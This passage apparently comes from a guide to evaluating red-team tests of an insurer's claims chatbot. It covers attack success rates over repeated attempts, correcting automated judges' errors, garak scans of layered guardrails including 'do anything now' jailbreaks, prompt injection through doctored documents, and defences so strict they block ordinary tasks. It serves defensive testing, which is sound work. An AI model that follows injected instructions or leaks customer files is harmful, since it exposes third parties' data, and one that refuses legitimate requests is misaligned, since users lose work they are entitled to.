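Suppose that ten attempts per goal reached 42% of the insurer's goals and that α was 0.3. The prediction for 100 attempts is 1 − 0.58 × 0.1^0.3, or 71%. With this α, every tenfold increase in attempts halves the share of goals still unreached. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per goal to predict the rate at 1,000. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They found that the ranking of two attack methods can change with the number of attempts. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, one method did worse than another with a single attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

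The method has limits that matter to the insurer. It treats attempts as independent, but a person may learn from failed attempts. The values of α and β apply only to the goals, attack and judge that produced them. The predicted rate also approaches 100% as attempts increase, so the formula would overstate the risk to a file that the lookup tool can't open.

### Published rates that measure different things

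Chouldechova and colleagues point out that "attack success rate" sounds like the share of attacks that succeed, but it is normally the share of goals reached. Researchers can therefore raise the rate just by making a goal easier to reach.

In a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on the same model, the newer method scored 0.89 and the older one 0.31. The researchers generated 392 responses to each harmful request with the newer method and kept the one that looked most successful, but generated only one response with the older method. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding each time, the chance of at least one success in 392 responses is 98%. The newer method may still be better, but we can't tell from these scores.

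Chouldechova and colleagues then ran their own experiments on Llama 2, an old family of models from Meta. They varied the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. At most settings, about 20% of single responses were successes. But as the randomness increased, more requests succeeded at least once in 49 tries, because many that had almost never worked began to work occasionally. In the table above, this corresponds to moving from the lower rows towards the upper ones while the average stays the same.

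In another experiment, they took 160 requests from an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one, unmodified, 50 times to a Llama 2 model with settings that made its output very random. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best jailbreak had scored 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, and many of the others had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. The experiment does show that a jailbreak given 50 tries should be compared with 50 tries of the plain request.

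Some of those 160 "harmful" requests also broke no policy. Besides the political prompts described earlier, the set included a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work, which a model can answer without breaking the rules under any reasonable reading. In a few categories, including adult content, the original study recorded success rates of 80% to 94% for unmodified requests. The insurer would make the same mistake if it counted a wife's request for her own joint policy as an attack.

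News reports can make attack success rates even harder to compare by putting figures from different tests side by side. In an article on how AI developers test their models, VentureBeat explains that Anthropic reported results from campaigns of 200 attempts while OpenAI reported single attempts. The article's table lists a success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 of 4.7% at one attempt and 0% at 200. These figures can't come from the same test, because further attempts can't undo a success. VentureBeat attributes the first to coding and the second to a test in which the model operated a computer.

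A model's attack success rate can vary greatly with the setting. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model worked through a graphical interface, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With extra safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. A buyer who asks for this model's attack success rate could truthfully be given any of these figures.

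Comparisons over time also need to account for the number of attempts behind each rate. Gray Swan's tests found a rate of 4.7% for Opus 4.5 and 5.5% for the later Opus 4.8, but the first figure is for one attempt and the second is for 15. The rate for Opus 4.5 had already reached 33.6% by the tenth attempt, so Opus 4.8 was probably much more secure, provided that Gray Swan used similar attacks both times. On the same 15-attempt measure, The Decoder reports 2.0% for Opus 5, and Anthropic describes its more recent Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the benchmark.

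The attackers' effort matters as much as the number of attempts. In the hijacking tests, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model using some of the agent's ordinary tasks, and tested them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on those other tasks, against the same model. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it has to pass, and a success rate from adaptive attacks shouldn't be compared with one from a list of old attacks.

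### When two rates may be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The quantities the rates are meant to measure must be worth comparing, and each rate must measure its quantity accurately. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition, however many patients it enrolled.

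Suppose two suppliers each offer the insurer a filter and quote an attack success rate for it. The insurer can rank the filters by those rates if all of the following are true. If any is false or unknown, the insurer should test both filters itself.

- Both suppliers counted the same result as a success. One of them may have counted any reply that wasn't a refusal, and the other only replies containing real customer data.
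- They used the same goals, or goals drawn in the same way from the same mix of attacks, and reaching any of the goals would really break the insurer's rules.
- Each goal got the same number of attempts, with the same maximum conversation length, and both suppliers combined the attempts in the same way. A rate per attempt isn't comparable with a rate per goal: in the top row of the table, ten attempts would give 12% per attempt and 72% per goal.
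- The attackers had similar skill, time and knowledge of the defence. This is hard to check in open competitions. CAISI helped to analyse one in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 models, and a rate per attempt from such an event mixes experts with beginners.
- Apart from the filters, the systems were the same, including the model version, instructions, tools and other safeguards.
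- The judge was about equally accurate on both sets of responses.
- The difference is too large to be luck. If one filter let through 24 of 200 attacks and the other let through 18 of a different 200, the two could easily be equally good.

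## Checking that the counted successes are real

The insurer's 24 successes are the automated judge's count. A claims handler has confirmed one of them as a real leak, but nobody has checked the other 23 or the 176 attacks that the judge counted as failures. The judge may count a success when the assistant has made up a realistic name and claim number, and it may miss a real leak in a reply that opens with an apology and a refusal.

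### Correcting the count

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it also counts as successes. As before, α is the true success rate. Real successes make up a share α of the responses, and failed attacks make up the remaining 1 − α, so the rate we should expect the judge to report is

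measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Solving for α gives

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the insurer's judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05. The estimated true rate is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 8.2%. About 15 of the 24 counted successes would be real leaks and 9 would be mistakes, and the judge would have missed about 2 more leaks. Even a 5% FPR produces this many mistakes because it applies to a large number of failed attacks. If the assistant had never leaked anything, this judge would still have counted about 10 successes in 200, which is as many as the insurer's 5% limit allows.

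Some researchers use a simpler correction, multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision (the share of counted successes that are real). Here the precision is about 62%, so the corrected rate is 7.4%. This removes the false successes but doesn't add back the leaks the judge missed. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) recommends the method for a judge that counts too many successes, but acknowledges that it doesn't help with one that misses them. Three general-purpose models that Gao prompted to act as judges found only 6% to 65% of the real successes.

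Correcting for the judge's errors can also raise the success rate. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared its automated judge with human labels on 600 responses. The judge agreed with the human labels 89.0% of the time and had a false positive rate of only 2.3%, but it missed 23.6% of the real successes. If the insurer's judge had the same error rates, the corrected success rate would be 13.1%. The assistant could therefore be either safer or less safe than the 24 counted successes suggest.

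Correcting the rate also makes it less certain, because the insurer has to estimate the TPR and FPR from a limited number of human-labelled responses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for both this uncertainty and random variation in the test sample. If the insurer had measured its judge's error rates on 100 real leaks and 100 failed attacks, the interval for the true rate would run from 0.4% to 15.3%. The uncorrected interval was entirely above the 5% limit, but this one extends below it, so the insurer can no longer rule out that the assistant meets the limit.

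Nearly all of the extra uncertainty comes from the false positive rate. If it were really 12%, all 24 successes could be mistakes. Lee and colleagues recommend first labelling a small pilot sample, with perhaps ten responses of each kind, and using the results to decide where further labels would narrow the interval most. Here, almost all of the further labels should go to failed attacks.

The correction works badly when the judge can hardly tell successes from failures. With a TPR of 0.30 and an FPR of 0.20, the formula divides by 0.10, so a change of one percentage point in the measured rate moves the estimate by ten percentage points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, advises checking the difference between the two rates before trusting any corrected figure. If the difference is small, the insurer needs a better judge.

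### Comparing two systems with the same judge

Using one judge for two systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 0.50. The judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, yet it measures a success rate of 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other. This can happen if its true and false positive rates are 0.76 and 0.16 on the first system but 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. A reader would wrongly conclude that the first system was safer, when only the judge's error rates differed.

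Real judges have this problem too. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a harmless type of response from Claude 2.1, an old Anthropic model, for a successful attack. They rarely made that mistake with other models. In the same study, a judge that followed fixed rules measured an attack success rate of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When an LLM judged the attacks, the rates were 64% and 36%, so Haiku appeared more vulnerable than Sonnet instead of less.

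Measuring the judge's errors on one system and using them to correct the results of another is also risky. Fiedler tried this with two models that had answered biology exam questions. The corrected comparison favoured the wrong model, and its confidence interval did not reveal the problem. The insurer could make this mistake when it tests a new output filter. If the filter replaces many answers with a standard refusal, the judge may make fewer errors, and the measured rate would fall even if the number of leaks stayed the same. The insurer should therefore check the judge separately with and without the filter.

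### A Coin Flip for Safety

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, March 2026) tested how well judges assess the output of real attacks. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models, which anyone can download. StrongREJECT, an automated judge, flagged responses that looked harmful. People then rated 6,642 of these from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted a rating of 3 or more as harmful.

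They compared four other judges with the human ratings, using a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, so that guessing would be right half the time. Many did little better than that. One of them, a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, correctly judged 45% of a Llama model's responses to unmodified harmful requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Making a judge stricter or more lenient didn't solve the problem.

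These errors changed which attack looked best. The Best-of-N method makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at each request, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. In one comparison, it had the highest measured success rate, but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. The insurer would have a milder version of this problem if it tried each goal ten times. With an FPR of 5% per attempt and independent mistakes, the judge would count at least one success on about 40% of goals even if the assistant never leaked anything.

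Some of the study's figures are inconsistent. Schwinn and colleagues report 6,642 labels in one place and 6,442 in another, but the two batches they describe (2,370 and 4,272) add up to 6,642. They also say the 1,437 harmful responses are 78% of the total, when 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. They probably swapped the two percentages, since they also report that higher harm ratings were less common. If so, only about one in five of the responses StrongREJECT had flagged was really harmful. The judges' average accuracy across all requests is 57% in the text and 53% in a caption, both close to chance.

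The study's limits matter more than these slips. People labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged, so the study can't show how many successes StrongREJECT missed. The selection also left out most plain refusals, which are the easiest responses to judge, so the four judges would probably have done better on a complete set of test results. Gao found that the same HarmBench classifier judged 90% of 596 responses correctly in the set used to validate it. The four attacked models were also small, with at most 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the judges were slightly more accurate on the larger ones. The insurer therefore can't assume that its own judge is as bad as a coin flip, or rely on an accuracy figure from someone else's data.

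### Why agreement between judges proves little

Counting a success only when several judges agree reduces false positives, but usually by less than it would if the judges made their mistakes independently. With independent mistakes, three judges that each had an FPR of 5% would all wrongly flag the same failed attack only about once in 8,000 cases. In practice, many judges have similar training data and often lack the same information. For example, if the assistant makes up a convincing claim, no judge can tell from the reply alone that it is fictional, so all three may well call it a leak.

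*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine LLM judges was equivalent to only about two independent ones, and that adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference. Schwinn and colleagues found several kinds of request on which their judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. The judges' average scores didn't clearly match the human ratings either.

Agreement can also be high simply because most attacks fail. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight LLM judges sort the same 900 responses into refusals, evasions, harmful answers and gibberish. One small judge agreed with a larger reference judge on 78.0% of the responses but labelled none of them harmful, while the reference judge labelled 128 harmful. The reference judge had classed 71.6% of the responses as refusals, so a program that called everything a refusal would have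 agreed with it nearly as often. Applying the rule of three to the small judge's zero would have put the true rate of harmful answers below 0.4%.

As a simple check, Bin Safi recommends publishing how often the judge used each label. The small judge counted 720 refusals, 180 evasions and no harmful answers. Those figures are a good reason to read some of the evasions, though they don't prove that anything is wrong. Disagreements between judges also help people decide which responses to read first.

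Better judges reduce the problem but don't remove it. On another 900 responses, the measured success rate still ranged from 12.2% to 24.8% across the five larger judges, which included Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

### Repeated successes, clearer criteria and human readers

Schwinn and colleagues suggest collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first. If 62% of flagged responses are real successes and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that three flagged responses are all false is about 5%. But if the assistant makes up the same address every time, three flags are no stronger evidence than one. Repeated flags are a sensible way to decide what to read first, but the insurer shouldn't dismiss a goal because the judge flagged it only once in ten attempts.

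Schwinn and colleagues also found that judges were right 70% of the time on the 41 requests that were easiest to judge. Such a selection may help researchers compare attacks, but the insurer shouldn't drop a goal just because the replies are hard for its judge to assess, since an attacker could still pursue it.

Clearer criteria help more. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) checked six ways of judging jailbreaks against human labels, using the same LLM for every method that needed a general-purpose one. The more structured methods agreed with people more reliably, while the others had most trouble with ambiguous responses that weren't refusals. Instead of asking "Did the attack succeed?", the insurer could ask separately whether the reply contains a fact about a particular person, whether that fact appears in another customer's file, and whether the logged-in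 customer has a right to know it. To answer the last two questions, the judge needs the relevant records as well as the conversation.

The wording of the criteria can also cause mistakes. Bin Safi's instructions described evasive answers partly by their style, such as fiction or disclaimers, and the small judges often called a harmful answer evasive when it was written as a story. Later decisions about borderline cases raised the share of responses that one judge counted as non-refusals by 16.3 percentage points, but hardly changed the share it counted as harmful. A team that counts every reply other than a refusal as a success would get a rate that depends heavily on such decisions, so the insurer should count leaks instead.

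Human labels can be wrong too. Timm and colleagues took the 84 responses on which their judge and the first human reader disagreed and had them relabelled by people who saw neither verdict. This changed 18 of the human labels and lowered the judge's measured miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. The team didn't recheck the responses on which the judge and the first reader had agreed, so any mistakes they shared remained, and the final figures may overstate the judge's accuracy.

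For the insurer, a claims handler who can open the files is better able to review the responses than a security expert who can't. Two people should independently label some of the same responses to check that the success criteria are precise enough before anyone concludes that the judge is at fault.

### How to audit the judge

With only 200 conversations, the simplest audit is to read them all. Reading the 24 counted successes would give the insurer the exact number of false ones, and reading the other 176 would show any successes the judge missed. The team would then need the correction formula only to estimate how accurate the judge will be on later tests.

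Larger tests need a sample. Suppose the testers try all 200 goals ten times and the judge flags 240 of the 2,000 responses. Staff read 100 flagged responses, chosen at random, and find 62 real leaks. They also read 200 of the 1,760 unflagged responses and find 2 leaks that the judge missed. The estimated number of real leaks is

240 × 62/100 + 1,760 × 2/200 ≈ 149 + 18 = 167

or about 8.3% of attempts. From these totals, the judge's TPR is about 0.89 and its FPR about 0.05.

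Staff read 42% of the flagged responses but only 11% of the unflagged ones, so the 300 responses they read under-represent the leaks that the judge missed. Scaling each group up to its full size before calculating the TPR and FPR corrects this. Without scaling, the TPR would be 97% (the judge had flagged 62 of the 64 leaks that staff found), which is too high.

The sample of unflagged responses needs to be fairly large. Finding two leaks in 200 responses is consistent with about 5 to 63 missed leaks among all 1,760. If staff had read only 50 and found none, there could still be more than 100 missed leaks by the rule of three.

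Readers shouldn't see the judge's verdict before they decide, because it could influence them. The sample should cover as many goals as possible and include enough typed messages and doctored documents to check the judge on each type. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each system and attack method.

Ready-made tools need the same check. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) shows that the success rates from tools that scan LLMs for weaknesses depend on the evaluator used, and proposes a verification step to estimate the evaluator's reliability and correct the results. According to *Detector Quality Metrics*, garak's developers measure their detectors' precision and recall (another name for the TPR) and combine them into a score called F1, with a confidence interval. F1 is useful for choosing between detectors tested on the same data, but the insurer can't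 put it into the correction formula, which needs the TPR and FPR separately. Precision also depends on how many real successes the test data contained, so it may be much lower on an application that resists most attacks.

### Successes that logs can confirm

Some results can be checked without a judge. If the attack's goal is to obtain a refund for a test customer who isn't owed one, the payment system's records show whether the money left the account. A judge that reads only the conversation might count a success because the assistant wrote "I have refunded £140", even though the payment system rejected the request. It might also miss a refund that the assistant issued but didn't mention.

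The same method works for unauthorised access to claim files. A short program can check whether the logged-in customer owns each file the lookup tool opened, allowing for joint policies and brokers. This catches cases where the assistant fetched another customer's file but revealed nothing from it, which the insurer records separately from leaks. The log of opened files has to come from the claims database or the lookup tool, because the model's own account may be wrong.

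Leaks in the reply itself are harder to confirm automatically. The testers can create fictional customers whose names and claim numbers appear nowhere else, and search the replies for those details. If the assistant gives a fictional customer's exact claim number, and the attacker didn't supply it, the number almost certainly came from the file. But a text search would miss a reply that says only that the family next door had a flood in March, so somebody still has to read a sample of the replies it didn't flag.

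## Finding which guardrail failed

A claims handler can confirm which of the 24 successes are real leaks, but the engineers still need to know which guardrail should have stopped each one. They can run the same attacks with and without each guardrail and compare the results, or follow a single leak through the logs. Comparing results is good for spotting the kinds of attack that still get through, while the logs are better for working out why.

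### Adding one guardrail at a time

The team attacks the bare model, then repeats the same attacks after adding each guardrail, keeping the model version, number of attempts and judge the same throughout. Some tools make this easy, such as the one in Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment*, which can attack a model with or without its guardrails, depending on where the tester points it. The insurer's "bare" version must keep the lookup tool and the claim files, because an assistant with no access to claims can't leak them.

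Suppose that with only the written instructions in place, attacks reach 65 of the 200 goals: 45 of the 150 that use typed messages and 20 of the 50 that use doctored documents. Adding the input filter cuts the typed successes from 45 to 8 but leaves the 20 document successes unchanged, because the filter never receives documents. The total falls from 65 to 28. An output filter then brings it down to the reported 24, of which 18 involve documents. A manager who saw only the totals would probably spend money on improving the input filter, which would not stop the document attacks.

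OpenAI recommends evaluating the guardrails in its own software one stage at a time. A team that tests several stages together needs to label each test case with whether it should trigger each guardrail.

### NVIDIA's scan of a sample bot

In December 2023, NVIDIA used garak to scan its ABC bot, a sample application that answers employees' questions about company policies. The bot ran on OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, now a very old model, so the scores are of little use for judging current applications. They are still useful for practising how to read such a comparison, because NVIDIA published detailed results as well as a summary.

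NVIDIA's *LLM Vulnerability Scanning* compares four configurations of the same model. The first is the bare model, and each later one adds a guardrail to the one before: general instructions, then fixed dialogue flows that refuse unwanted topics, then moderation, in which an LLM checks the user's message and the draft answer. The table shows protection rates, meaning the share of attacks that failed, for eight of the twelve categories.

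| garak category | What the attacks try to make the model do | Bare model | + instructions | + dialogue flows | + moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| continuation | Complete a partly written word as a slur | 92.8% | 69.5% | 99.3% | 100% |
| dan | Ignore its rules, through long "do anything now" jailbreaks | 27.3% | 40.7% | 61.3% | 52.7% |
| goodside | Mishandle an odd word, give way to a threat or invent facts about a person | 32.2% | 32.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
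| knownbadsignatures | Output harmless test strings that virus, spam and phishing scanners should catch | 4.0% | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| leakreplay | Repeat text from its training data | 76.8% | 85.7% | 89.6% | 100% |
| lmrc | Produce abuse, sexual content, quack medicine and similar material | 85.0% | 81.9% | 86.5% | 94.4% |
| malwaregen | Write malicious software | 50.2% | 92.2% | 93.7% | 100% |
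| snowball | Agree to something false, such as an impossible flight route | 34.5% | 82.1% | 99.0% | 100% |

With every layer on, nine of the twelve categories score 100%. The other three are "dan", "goodside" and "lmrc". The detailed results suggest that only "dan" is clearly a problem, and even its score is hard to interpret.

### What the detailed results add

NVIDIA's *garak run*, the detailed report on the bot with instructions alone, records five answers to each prompt and gives percentages without counts. Readers can sometimes work out the counts. For example, the three test strings in "knownbadsignatures" scored 96%, 96% and 100%. Those scores fit 25 answers per string, so the category's 97.3% is probably 73 passes out of 75.

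The rise from 4.0% to 97.3% probably happened because the instructions made the bot decline requests that had nothing to do with company policy. Nobody had added a scanner, so the bot would be no better at recognising a real virus than before. According to garak's documentation, the virus string is a suitable test only for systems that are supposed to scan for viruses.

The fall in "continuation" is harder to explain. The 69.5% is the average of two detectors' pass rates. One detector passed every answer, while the other, which looks for slurs, passed only 39.1%. The test's name suggests that it used about 80 prompts. If so, the fall is too large to be due to chance. Perhaps the instructions made the bot more likely to finish whatever the user had started, but we can't confirm that from the scores. The dialogue flows raised the score by more than it had fallen, so a team that tested only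 the finished bot would not have noticed the fall.

"Goodside" contains three tests by Riley Goodside, who discovered the attacks. After NVIDIA added the dialogue flows, two of them scored 100% and the third scored 0%, for an average of 66.7%. The third test asks about a string of letters that some models have trouble repeating. According to garak's documentation, its detector fails any answer that lacks the expected word, including a refusal, so no guardrail that works by refusing could have raised the category above 66.7%. By contrast, the test that threatens the model passes any answer that isn't pure data in the requested format, including a refusal.

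The detailed reports also cover a category called "glitch", which NVIDIA's summary omits. Its prompts tell the model to repeat unusual words, and it uses the same detector. Its score fell from 43.6% with instructions to 4.8% with dialogue flows, probably because the bot had begun to refuse. This hints that the guardrails might also block legitimate requests, which NVIDIA acknowledges it didn't test.

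### Why the "dan" score fell

The "dan" category has 15 jailbreaks, apparently with one prompt and five answers each, or 75 answers in all. With so few answers, a fall from 61.3% to 52.7% could easily be due to chance.

It could also come from the way garak scores the answers. One detector looks for signs that the jailbreak worked. A second, according to garak's documentation, looks for refusal wording typical of ChatGPT and fails any answer without it. The score is the average of the two, so an answer that ignores the jailbreak and talks about the employee handbook gets only half the full score. If moderation replaced some ChatGPT-style refusals with a standard message that isn't on garak's list of refusal phrases, the score would fall even though the bot was no less safe.

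Averaging the detectors separately gives a clearer picture of the earlier rise:

| "dan" detector | Instructions only | With dialogue flows |
|---|---|---|
| No sign that the jailbreak worked | 69.3% | 81.3% |
| Recognised refusal wording | 12.0% | 41.3% |
| Average of the two | 40.7% | 61.3% |

Most of the gain from 40.7% to 61.3% came from more answers containing refusal phrases. The share that resisted the jailbreak rose by only 12 percentage points. The two detectors can disagree widely. In a scan of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in the vulnerability database AVID (2026), all 127 answers to one such attack passed the jailbreak detector, but only 67 passed the refusal detector.

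Averages can hide failures as well as exaggerate them. When NVIDIA added the dialogue flows, the "dan" score rose by 20 points, but one of the 15 jailbreaks went from failing in all five attempts to succeeding in all five, according to the jailbreak detector. In "lmrc", the average rose from 81.9% to 86.5% while the score for sexualised comments about people fell from 53.3% to zero, apparently based on 15 answers. These samples are tiny, but the results are a good reason to read the answers before deciding that a layer has helped.

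### A newer scan with a suspicious column

Martin (2026) repeated the experiment with Meta's Llama 3.3 model in *docs*, a proposed update to NVIDIA's documentation that was still awaiting approval in March 2026. This time "dan" reached 100% with every layer on. The weak categories were "tap", prompts from an automated jailbreak method, at 11%, and "topic", prompts meant to draw the bot into controversial subjects, at 47%. An insurer might tolerate an assistant that gives its opinion on politics, but it should look closely at the "tap" result.

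The scans aren't comparable because, between the two, garak switched from reporting each category's mean score to reporting its lower quartile, the score that separates the worst quarter of results from the rest.

In the new table, protection against one kind of prompt injection was 100% on the bare model, 10% with instructions and 100% again with dialogue flows. Several other categories showed a similar drop and recovery. It's hard to see why general instructions would weaken protection so much, and an accidental swap of the first two columns would explain most of the pattern. Anyone who finds a result like this should check the labels and rerun the bare model before rewriting the instructions.

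### Testing a guardrail alone, or taking it away

NVIDIA's design measures each guardrail only by what it catches that the earlier ones missed. If NVIDIA had added moderation first, most of the gains that now seem to come from the instructions might well have been attributed to moderation.

*How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, a study by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, shows that the number of harmful replies an output filter catches can depend heavily on whether input filters run first. In tests completed by March 2025, the team sent 123 jailbreaks to three cloud platforms running the same model. With the input filters on, the output filters caught 2, 1 and 0 harmful replies. With the input filters off, the model refused 109 of the requests, and the output filters caught 9, 13 and 8 of the remaining 14. The first test alone would have made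 the third platform's output filter look useless, although it caught more than half of the harmful replies that reached it in the second.

The opposite approach is to remove one guardrail from the complete set, which is the best way to find out what the insurer would lose by switching it off. However, if two filters catch the same attacks, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both look unnecessary even though the application needs at least one of them.

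*Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) reviewed how researchers measure each layer's contribution and found that some add layers one by one, some remove them, and some test each layer alone. The insurer therefore has good reason to ask a supplier which method it used to produce its figures. A team can also combine methods. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations, including no defence, individual defences, all defences together, and all except the output filter.

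For the insurer, a sensible minimum is to test the application with no filters, with each filter alone, with all the filters, and with all but one, leaving out each filter in turn. Two filters require only four configurations, because removing one leaves the other alone. Five filters require twelve, and the team may prefer to test only the filters it is thinking of replacing.

### Following one leak through the logs

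To find out why a particular attack succeeded, which these comparisons don't show, an engineer takes one confirmed leak and checks every guardrail that could have stopped it. For each guardrail, the engineer checks whether the relevant text reached it, whether it classified the text correctly, and whether the application acted on the result.

In the earlier finding, a tester posed as a relative of the claimant. The log might show that the input filter received the whole message and gave it a risk score of 0.15, well below its blocking threshold of 0.80. The message looked like an ordinary family enquiry, and the filter couldn't check whether the sender was entitled to see the file. The model then called the lookup tool, which opened the file without checking who owned it. The output filter received a reply containing a name, an address and a payment. It let the reply through because customers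 often ask for their own details, and the application hadn't passed it the logged-in user's identity.

An attack through the plumber's report would leave a different record. The input filter received only the customer's innocent question. The retrieval filter scored the report 0.71 and let it pass. The output filter flagged the draft answer, but the application sent it anyway because someone had left that filter on a trial setting that records problems without blocking anything.

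The logs need to contain the input each guardrail received, which may differ from what the customer or the plumber wrote. If a filter reads only the first 2,000 characters of a report, instructions on the third page never reach it. Each entry should also include the score, the blocking limit, the verdict and what the application did next, all under one conversation number. garak's log, described in *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024), can't show which filter let an attack through, because garak tests the application from outside. The insurer's engineers have to record that themselves.

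If the input filter blocks a message, the output filter never runs, so its blank log entry doesn't mean that it would have allowed the reply. The model's trained refusals produce no score. The engineer can see that the model called a tool but not why, and can only investigate by rerunning the conversation with one change at a time and checking how often the result differs.

*DefenseComposer* (2026) applies a similar method to whole sets of defences, comparing each defence's input with its output. A set of four defences reduced the attack success rate to 0.0%, but the agent completed only 5.0% of its ordinary tasks. A set of two allowed 0.4% of attacks to succeed and let the agent complete 77.5% of its tasks. An earlier defence can stop attacks by deleting information the agent needs, so a set of defences that has broken the application can look secure to a team that measures only the attack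 success rate.

### Four causes of failure

Most failures that an engineer finds in this way fall under one of four causes, though a single leak may involve several.

| Cause | Sign in the logs | Example at the insurer | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | No guardrail acted at the point where the failure happened | The lookup tool doesn't check who owns a file | Send the tool a plain request for a stranger's file |
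| Misconfigured | The guardrail was switched off, or the application ignored its verdict | The output filter records problems without blocking replies | Correct the setting and replay the conversation |
| Badly tuned | The guardrail received everything it needed but reached the wrong verdict | The retrieval filter scores a doctored report 0.71 and blocks only at 0.80 | Score known attacks and genuine reports, and compare the results at several limits |
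| Unable to see the relevant information | The guardrail lacked something that a correct verdict required | The output filter receives the reply but not the customer's identity | Give a claims handler only the same information and ask for a verdict |

Teams can easily confuse the last two, because in both cases the log shows harmful text with a low score. An output filter that has no information about who is logged in will make mistakes at any limit. Lowering the limit would block honest customers who ask about their own claims and still let some strangers' details through.

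Counting the causes of all the confirmed leaks also helps to set priorities. Suppose that in all 15 confirmed leaks, the lookup tool opened a file the customer had no right to see. The leaks may have got past the filters for different reasons, but one ownership check would have stopped them all.

### Why miss rates can't simply be multiplied

Engineers often use several guardrails so that one can fail without causing harm, a principle known as defence in depth. Suppose the insurer has two filters, and each misses 100 out of 1,000 attacks. If their failures are independent, the second filter misses 10% of the 100 attacks that get past the first, so only 10 get through. But if both filters have the same weaknesses, the second catches none of those 100. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses similar arithmetic to show the appeal of combining safety techniques, and examines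 how shared weaknesses undermine the combination.

Most real pairs of filters are probably somewhere in between. For two filters that each miss a share m of attacks, the share that both miss is

m² + φ × m(1 − m)

Here φ is the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites a test of seven jailbreak defences in which all 15 pairs that could be measured had correlations between 0.30 and 0.75. With m = 10%, that range would give a joint miss rate of 3.7% to 7.8%, several times the 1% you would get by multiplying the two miss rates. The paper also cites pre-LLM work by Knight and Leveson, who found that separately written versions of an ordinary program didn't fail independently.

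Filters can fail together even if they have no flaw in common, because some attacks are harder to stop than others. Suppose that 90% of attacks are easy and 10% are hard, and that two filters each miss 1% of the easy attacks and 91% of the hard ones. Each filter misses 10% of attacks overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, 83% of the hard attacks and about 8.3% of all attacks get past both. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) attributes 71% or 83% of the correlation between its seven defences to differences in attack difficulty, depending on the statistical method.

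The insurer can measure the overlap by running both filters on every attack, including those the other filter has already blocked. If each misses 20 of 200 attacks and 9 of the misses are the same, the joint miss rate is 4.5%, whereas multiplying the two miss rates would give 1%. Reading those nine attacks may show what they have in common. If all nine came from doctored documents, for example, a third filter that reads only the customer's messages would be a waste of money.

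Even an estimate based on this overlap can be too optimistic. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the results for six separate layers predicted that attacks would succeed in 47.3% of cases, but attacks on all six together succeeded in 57.3%. The insurer therefore still has to test the complete application, including with attacks designed for its combination of layers.

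## Rating how serious each finding is

Once the engineers know which guardrail let each attack through, they have to decide what to repair first. A severity rating has to reflect both how often an attack works and how much harm one success does. The testers already have the attack success rates, but sorting the findings by those alone would leave out the harm.

### How often an attack works and how much harm it does

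Suppose the testers find a way to make the assistant write poems instead of discussing insurance, and it works in 60% of attempts. Another attack obtains a stranger's claim file, but in only 1% of attempts. The average harm per attempt is

chance of success × harm from one success

The poem attack works 60 times as often, so it does more harm on average only if a leaked file is less than 60 times as bad as a poem. A poem uses a little of the insurer's computing time and perhaps causes some embarrassment. A leaked file gives a stranger somebody's name, address and payments, and the insurer can't get them back. Nearly everyone would say the leak is far more than 60 times as bad, so the insurer can rank it higher without working out exactly how much harm either does.

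Repeated attempts widen the gap between the two findings. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of obtaining a file, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of obtaining at least one. Repeating the other attack 100 times produces only poems, about 60 of them.

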